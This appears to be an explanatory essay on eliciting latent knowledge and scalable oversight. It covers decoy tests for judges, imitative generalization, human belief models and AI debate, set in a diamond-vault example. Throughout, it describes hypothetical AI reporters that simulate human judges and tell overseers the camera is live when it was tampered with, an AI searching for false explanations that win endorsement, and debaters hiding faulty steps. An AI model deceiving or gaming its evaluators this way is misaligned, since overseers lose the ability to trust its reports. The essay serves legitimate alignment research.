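The results in Li and colleagues' table show why this needs a comparison. Suppose the description mentions the slow clock for 15 of 20 copies that learned about it. That is impressive if the description also mentions it for only one of 20 copies that didn't. If it mentions it for 15 of those too, the fact is coming from the describer. The people who plant the fact should therefore keep it from the describer and use several different facts.

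Natural language autoencoders have done better on tests of this kind than the tools Li and colleagues examined. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them to models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three such models read the same text, and the descriptions gave a different answer for each. A describer that merely reconstructed the text could not have told the models apart. Planting a fact alters the predictor, so it also matters whether an autoencoder still works after its target has changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that it usually does when the target is lightly retrained, although the reconstructions became noticeably worse for the largest model they tested.

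Success with planted facts doesn't guarantee success with real ones. A secret word that researchers added through brief training may be easier to find than a fact about transistors that the predictor picked up gradually. Šekrst and Geld point out that for hidden goals and deliberate deception, the only known answers are the ones researchers have planted, and a model in real use has no such answers to check against.

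### The decoy test

In the first two steps, the team finds out which explanations are true. In the third, it tests whether the judges can tell true explanations from false ones. The team mixes the true explanations with *decoys*, which are deliberately false, and counts how often the judges endorse each kind.

The decoys have to be close to the truth, or a reader who struggles to spot a single false claim could still get a perfect score. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an autoencoder's own rebuilding model as a stand-in for a human reader. It ranked the true account of an activation above accounts of unrelated activations in all 320 comparisons. When a rival account was fluent and differed in only one claim, it ranked the true one higher only 60.2% of the time. That result comes from just 35 comparisons and is about one and a half standard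 errors above the 50% expected from guessing, so it may have been no better than chance. The experiment tested claims that someone could check against the text, so it doesn't show how well anyone would judge claims about the model's own processing.

Suppose the team has 40 explanations that passed the earlier steps. For each, it writes a decoy that changes one claim, such as "K is on when the camera brightens the picture" in place of "K is on when the picture freezes". The decoy has the same length and confident tone, and the team has already shown by intervention that it is false. The team shows judges the 80 explanations in random order, never gives one judge both an explanation and its decoy, and doesn't reveal how many are false. The judges may experiment on the predictor but can't see the team's results.

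The table shows how three groups of judges might do. The last column assumes that half the explanations they will meet later are true.

| Judges | True explanations endorsed | Decoys endorsed | Chance that an endorsed explanation is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 90% |
| Group B | 36 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 55% |
| Group C | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 50% |

All three groups recognize 90% of the true explanations, so a team that never used decoys would rate them equally. An endorsement from Group C is no evidence that an explanation is true, and one from Group B is almost none. Even if Group B's judges couldn't tell true explanations from decoys at all, a gap as large as theirs would appear by chance about one time in seven.

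Group A's result is also uncertain because the group saw only 40 decoys. Its real rate of endorsing false explanations could plausibly be as high as 24%, which would lower the 90% in the last column to 79%. The 90% also depends on how many explanations are true to begin with. If the tool that produces them is right only one time in five, an explanation that Group A endorses has about a 69% chance of being true, compared with 23% for one that Group B endorses.

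As with the choice of courses, the problem gets worse if the AI searches for whatever wins endorsement. If Group A endorses one decoy in ten, an AI that tries 20 independent false explanations has about an 88% chance of getting at least one endorsed. The team should therefore have an AI write some of the decoys and tell it to make them as convincing as it can.

The decoy test answers Jacovi and Goldberg's objection because the team uses interventions, rather than anyone's impression, to determine which explanations are faithful, and then tests the judges against the results. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that nobody would find a perfectly faithful explanation, and asked for a way to say when one is faithful enough to use. The team can set such a threshold for each subject. It might accept its judges' verdicts on the path from the lens to the screen, where the judges reject nine decoys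 in ten, but not on the door locks, where they do no better than Group C.

If judges fail on K, the team should correct the lesson and retest them with new decoys before counting their answers to Question 1. The team must also discard old verdicts that relied on the brightening story, including those that happened to be right.

The owner's family needs a shorter version of the test before it considers Question 2, whether this is the diamond the owner put there. The true account is that the diamond is rebuilt every night, and a good decoy is that the AI removes the stone, polishes it and puts it back. A family that heard only about the polishing would probably say "yes" without hesitation, but its answer would be based on a false account of what happened.

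## Training a reporter on the judges' verdicts

Suppose the lessons are true of the predictor, and the endorsement standard correctly defines the right answer as the one a fully taught judge would endorse. The owner still can't convene a panel of judges every morning, so she wants a reporter that gives the judges' answers by itself. The obvious way to get one is to collect the judges' verdicts and train the reporter to match them.

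Real judges have learned only some of the relevant information in the predictor. A reporter can therefore match all their verdicts by simulating people who know what they know, and then go wrong where the answer depends on the rest. If the judges had learned all of it, a reporter that merely imitated them would be correct by definition. Christiano and colleagues tried to escape this problem by imagining better and better labelers, but each time they found a bad reporter that would still match every label.

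### An operator who knows what she did

One improvement is to let a trusted person run the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the case herself. Suppose there are 100 software flaws in the camera that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the picture is live, but the operator knows it isn't. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right, so the labels now distinguish the two.

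But another bad reporter matches the operator's labels by simulating a more patient observer, who checks for all 100 flaws. This works because the operator's plan uses only ideas that people already have, so an observer could follow it if the operator explained it. Reasoning perfectly about every such idea would take too much computation, so Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that does the best it can. It misses some of the operator's tricks, but only when the predictor misses them too, and then the direct translator gives the same wrong answer. The labels therefore don't favor the direct translator. Once the vault's AI exploits the unknown property of transistors, the bad reporter wrongly reports that the picture is live.

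### Teaching the operator more science

The operator could learn about transistors from AI assistants that speed up science, and then stage tampering that relies on what she has learned. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that developers can train such assistants to be honest. But their protein-folding example suggests that teaching people what the predictor knows may take much more computation than training the predictor did.

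"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls for a method that adds only a little to the cost of the predictor, because there will probably be strong incentives to build systems like the SmartVault whether or not anyone can make them honest. Suppose a team can spend an extra 10% of the predictor's training budget, but teaching people everything the predictor knows would cost ten times the full budget. The team can then afford about 1% of the lessons. A reporter that simulates someone who has taken only those lessons will match every label the team can produce.

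The judges' verdicts also take a long time to collect. If a taught judge can settle 20 cases a day, 10,000 verdicts will take her 500 working days, on top of her year of lessons. The developers may have replaced the predictor by the time she finishes.

### Searching for the best change to human beliefs

Imitative generalization, proposed by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, is meant to avoid the effort of doing science by searching directly for the beliefs that would help people predict best. In the vault, it would work as follows.

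1. Collect past cases. In each case *i*, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the earlier footage and the actions, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is what the camera showed next.
2. Let *z* stand for a possible change to people's beliefs, such as a set of new rules about memory chips.
3. Ask people, with AI assistance, to make forecasts as if they had accepted various changes. Train a model to imitate them, so that it can supply *P*<sub>H</sub>(*y* | *x*, *z*), the probability they would give to *y* after accepting *z*.
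4. Ask people how plausible each change was before they saw the data, and train a model to imitate those judgments too. This gives the prior probability *P*<sub>H</sub>(*z*).
5. Search for the change that maximizes

> log *P*<sub>H</sub>(*z*) + Σ<sub>i</sub> log *P*<sub>H</sub>(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>, *z*)

6. Have people adopt the winning change, operate the vault with it, and label the results.

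The sum rewards changes that fit the data, while the prior penalizes changes that people find far-fetched. The hope is that this search can find knowledge that ordinary science would take much longer to reach, using about as much computation as training the predictor. If it can, the resulting labels would expose a reporter that simulates people taught by ordinary science.

As an earlier section explained, the best net for prediction may have no node for a diamond, so people can't use it to label questions about one. The prior's apparent protection against this weakens as data accumulates. The table compares three changes in an invented example, using natural logarithms. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

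| Change to people's beliefs | Prior probability | Probability given to what the screen showed each night | Score after 20 nights | Score after 1,000 nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.5 | −14.0 | −693.3 |
| Add a rule about transistors and keep the rest | 0.001 | 0.9 | −9.0 | −112.3 |
| Adopt an unfamiliar net with no node for a diamond | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.99 | −27.8 | −37.7 |

After 20 nights the search picks the rule about transistors, which is what the team wants. From night 218 onward it picks the unfamiliar net. Lowering that net's prior to 10<sup>−24</sup> would only delay the switch until night 508.

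### Looking at how the reporter gets its answer

Because these labels can't rule out every bad reporter, Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing reporters for how they compute their answers. A human simulator needs the forecast video, which the predictor computes last, whereas the direct translator can use the predictor's earlier computation of where the diamond is. Training could therefore penalize reporters that depend on late stages of the predictor's computation.

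Their counterexample is a careful robber who first rigs the camera to always show a diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has inferred that he rigged the camera, a bad reporter can infer that no human will ever believe the diamond was stolen. It answers "the diamond is safe" before the predictor has computed whether he takes it. The penalty then favors the bad reporter because it finishes sooner.

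They think penalizing computation time is more promising. Simulating human reasoning may be slow, while the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They can't rule out a set of training questions hard enough that answering honestly would take less computation, but they haven't found one.

### When correct verdicts reward honesty

Friedl and colleagues model the problem with causal influence diagrams and show that when verdicts are correct, rewarding truthful answers also rewards honesty. They call an answer honest if it gives the AI's own best guess, and *truthful* if it matches the facts. For example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he repeats one of their mistaken calls, he is honest but not truthful. Now suppose a perfect video review checks every call after the match and he earns a bonus for each correct one. He does best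 by always giving the call he thinks most likely to be right, which is also the honest call.

They also prove that the honest policies and the truthful ones are the same if the AI's observations are enough to determine the answer and the AI is capable enough. The proof uses an earlier theorem that any AI performing almost optimally under every change to its environment must have an almost correct causal model of it. Given the observations, a perfectly correct model would assign the true answer a probability of 1. An almost correct model must therefore assign it more than 1/2 once the error is small enough, which makes the true answer the AI's best guess.

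The theorem covers almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the state of the world and the answer does not affect anything that influences the reward. The second condition might not hold if the reporter's answers decide which plan the vault carries out.

Human judges make mistakes, but some of these do no harm. Friedl and colleagues call mistakes *learnable* if, given what the AI observes, the most probable verdict sometimes differs from the most probable truth. If a judge presses the wrong button at random in 10% of cases, the reporter's best guess about the camera is still the answer most likely to match her verdict, so honest answers still earn the most reward. But suppose she has learned the false story from the last section, that variable K brightens the picture, when K really means that the picture is frozen. She then says "live" whenever K is on, so a reporter that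 says "frozen" loses the reward every time, and a capable one will learn to say "live".

### How many wrong labels are too many?

Even a few learnable mistakes can favor a simulator. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if a learner needs only 10,000 labels to arrive at the honest reporter, it can tolerate any error rate significantly below 1 in 10,000.

The error rate has to be "significantly below" 1 in 10,000 because at exactly that rate, a set of 10,000 labels has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. At 1 in 100,000 the chance is about 10%, and at one in a million it is 1%. No exam of a practical size could confirm such low rates. To show with 95% confidence that judges err less than once in 100,000 cases, the team would need them to judge about 300,000 staged cases without a mistake. The 59 tampering cases in the mastery test support only a rate below about 5%, which could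 still mean 500 wrong labels in 10,000.

Requiring several judges to agree doesn't remove the mistakes they share. If an error in a lesson they all took misleads them in one case in 1,000, they will agree on the wrong answer at least that often.

By the same rule, a learner that needed only 100 labels could tolerate any error rate significantly below 1 in 100. But Christiano and colleagues warn that methods that make learning more efficient may also favor the human simulator. They also expect that learning the honest reporter may take a lot of data in the hardest cases, where it is relatively complex.

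They suggest two ways to keep errors out of the labels. One is to penalize an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than some alternative. On the morning after a rebuilding, "nothing has happened to the diamond" is unambiguously worse than "it has the same design but new atoms", so training penalizes it. For Question 2, whether this is the diamond the owner put there, neither "yes" nor "no" is unambiguously worse than the other, so training doesn't penalize either for being the worse of the two.

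The other is to train an AI critic to point out how a judge might be wrong. When K is on, the critic could say that a frozen picture would look just like a brightened one at dusk, and the judge could then decline to give a verdict. Christiano and colleagues don't mind if people often decline, as long as enough confident verdicts remain. They think the critic's job is relatively easy for an AI that can predict both what will happen and what people will conclude.

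When judges decline to label the mornings they find unclear, the training data loses the cases that would best separate an honest reporter from a simulator. Both reporters match the labels that remain, so the developers are little better off than when they started. They should therefore treat each withheld label as a reason to inspect the room, and add the case to the training data if the inspection settles the question.

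### Learning from a mistaken verdict

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, would rather reinterpret a mistaken verdict than discard it. They study ratings of how good an AI's behavior was, not answers to questions. In an early experiment by other researchers, people watching a video sometimes praised a robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If developers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat her praise as praise for grasping.

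Their *human belief model* assumes that people value certain features of behavior and add them up:

> her rating = Σ (how strongly she *believes* a feature is present × how much she values it)

> true value = Σ (how strongly the feature *is* present × how much she values it)

Developers who know both sets of strengths can work out from the ratings how much she values each feature, then use those values to score what really happened.

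For example, suppose a programmer rates several programs and doesn't notice that one has a security hole. Her ratings are then consistent with any view of security holes, including that she likes them. Suppose she gives that program 2 points because it works, then gives −3 to an equally good program in which she notices a similar hole. The difference shows that she values a hole at −5, so the first program was also worth −3 to her. Her rating of 2 was mistaken, but developers could still learn from it because they knew she had believed the program had no hole.

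Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the ratings leave no ambiguity about the true value. A model is complete, for example, if every combination of feature strengths that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator sometimes believes she sees. In practice, this requires her to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time.

Developers are unlikely to know exactly which features the evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute model is good enough. A substitute *covers* the true model if, whatever the evaluator values, it can reproduce both her ratings and the true values. If it is also complete, developers who fit it to her ratings will recover the true values. A substitute covers the true model whenever one linear map turns its features into hers, both for what is really present and for what she believes is present. Developers don't have to find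 this map. The substitute can therefore use an unfamiliar ontology, but the match has to be exact. Lang and Forré leave to future work how much harm a slightly wrong match would do.

They suggest building a substitute that uses the activations of a large AI model as its features. To represent what the evaluator believes, they suggest either prompting the same model to think like a typical human evaluator or using a less capable version from earlier in training. They describe this part as the most speculative.

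The vault's team could try the same approach with verdicts in place of ratings. When K is on, the judge says "live" because she believes the picture is brightened. Training would connect her verdict to the activations for a brightened picture, and the reporter would then apply what it learned to the activations for a frozen picture. But this requires a linear map from the predictor's variables to the judge's, and under ontology mismatch such a map may not exist.

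### Debate as a cheaper judge

Debate is a way to get verdicts without giving the judge a year of lessons. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge only has to follow the points they disagree on. She doesn't need to understand the whole path from the lens to the screen if the systems disagree only about one memory cell that somebody can test.

Lang and Forré cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that support debate on reading comprehension tasks. These studies also found that judges were better at identifying the truth when researchers optimized the debaters to be persuasive. More recent results are mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how often weaker AI systems could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead on a rating scale like the one used in chess, the estimated success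 rate was about 52% in the debate game and below 15% in each of the other three.

A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long that its opponent can't find the faulty step, even though it knows the conclusion is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes a kind of stability, roughly that small errors about many minor claims don't add up to a different answer.

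Human judges may also side with whoever makes more claims. Persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this, although they used ordinary conversations rather than debates.

The original problem remains even when the debate is good. Friedl and colleagues define an evaluator broadly enough to include procedures other than one person's assessment. Their results therefore apply to debate too, and a reporter trained on the outcomes may learn to predict which side would win. Christiano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion even assuming that debate works as intended, because the debaters may still not be able to teach people what the predictor knows within the budget.

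Debate is therefore most useful for finding cases to inspect and objections to answer. The table applies this conclusion and the error budget to the vault. A verdict is safe to train on if it is very unlikely to reward a wrong answer, but even a perfect set of such verdicts would not guarantee an honest reporter.

| Verdict | Train on it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (does the camera show the real room?): "no", after the team secretly fed old footage to the screen | Yes | The team knows the answer without relying on the judges |
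| Question 1: "yes", after people inspected both the room and the signal | Yes | The inspection would have revealed a false picture |
| Question 1: "yes" from every judge while K is on, with no inspection | No | They may all have learned the same false account of K |
| Question 1: "yes", although some of the predictor's variables changed in ways nobody can explain | No | The judges may lack the concept that would reveal the tampering |
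| Question 1: "no", after a debate but with no inspection | Not yet | The objection is a reason to look, and the result can then supply the label |
| Question 2 (is this the diamond I put there?): "no", after the team swapped the stone for a glass copy | Yes | The copy has neither the atoms nor the design of the original, so the answer is "no" whichever the owner means |
| Question 2: a bare "yes" or "no" after a rebuilding | No | The answer depends on what the owner meant |
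| Question 2: "yes" after a rebuilding, when the owner has said that she means the design | Yes, with her meaning written into the question | The reporter should not learn to give the same answer to an owner who means the atoms |
| Question 2: "the same design in new atoms", after physicists have confirmed the rebuilding | Yes | It is true whichever meaning the owner has in mind |
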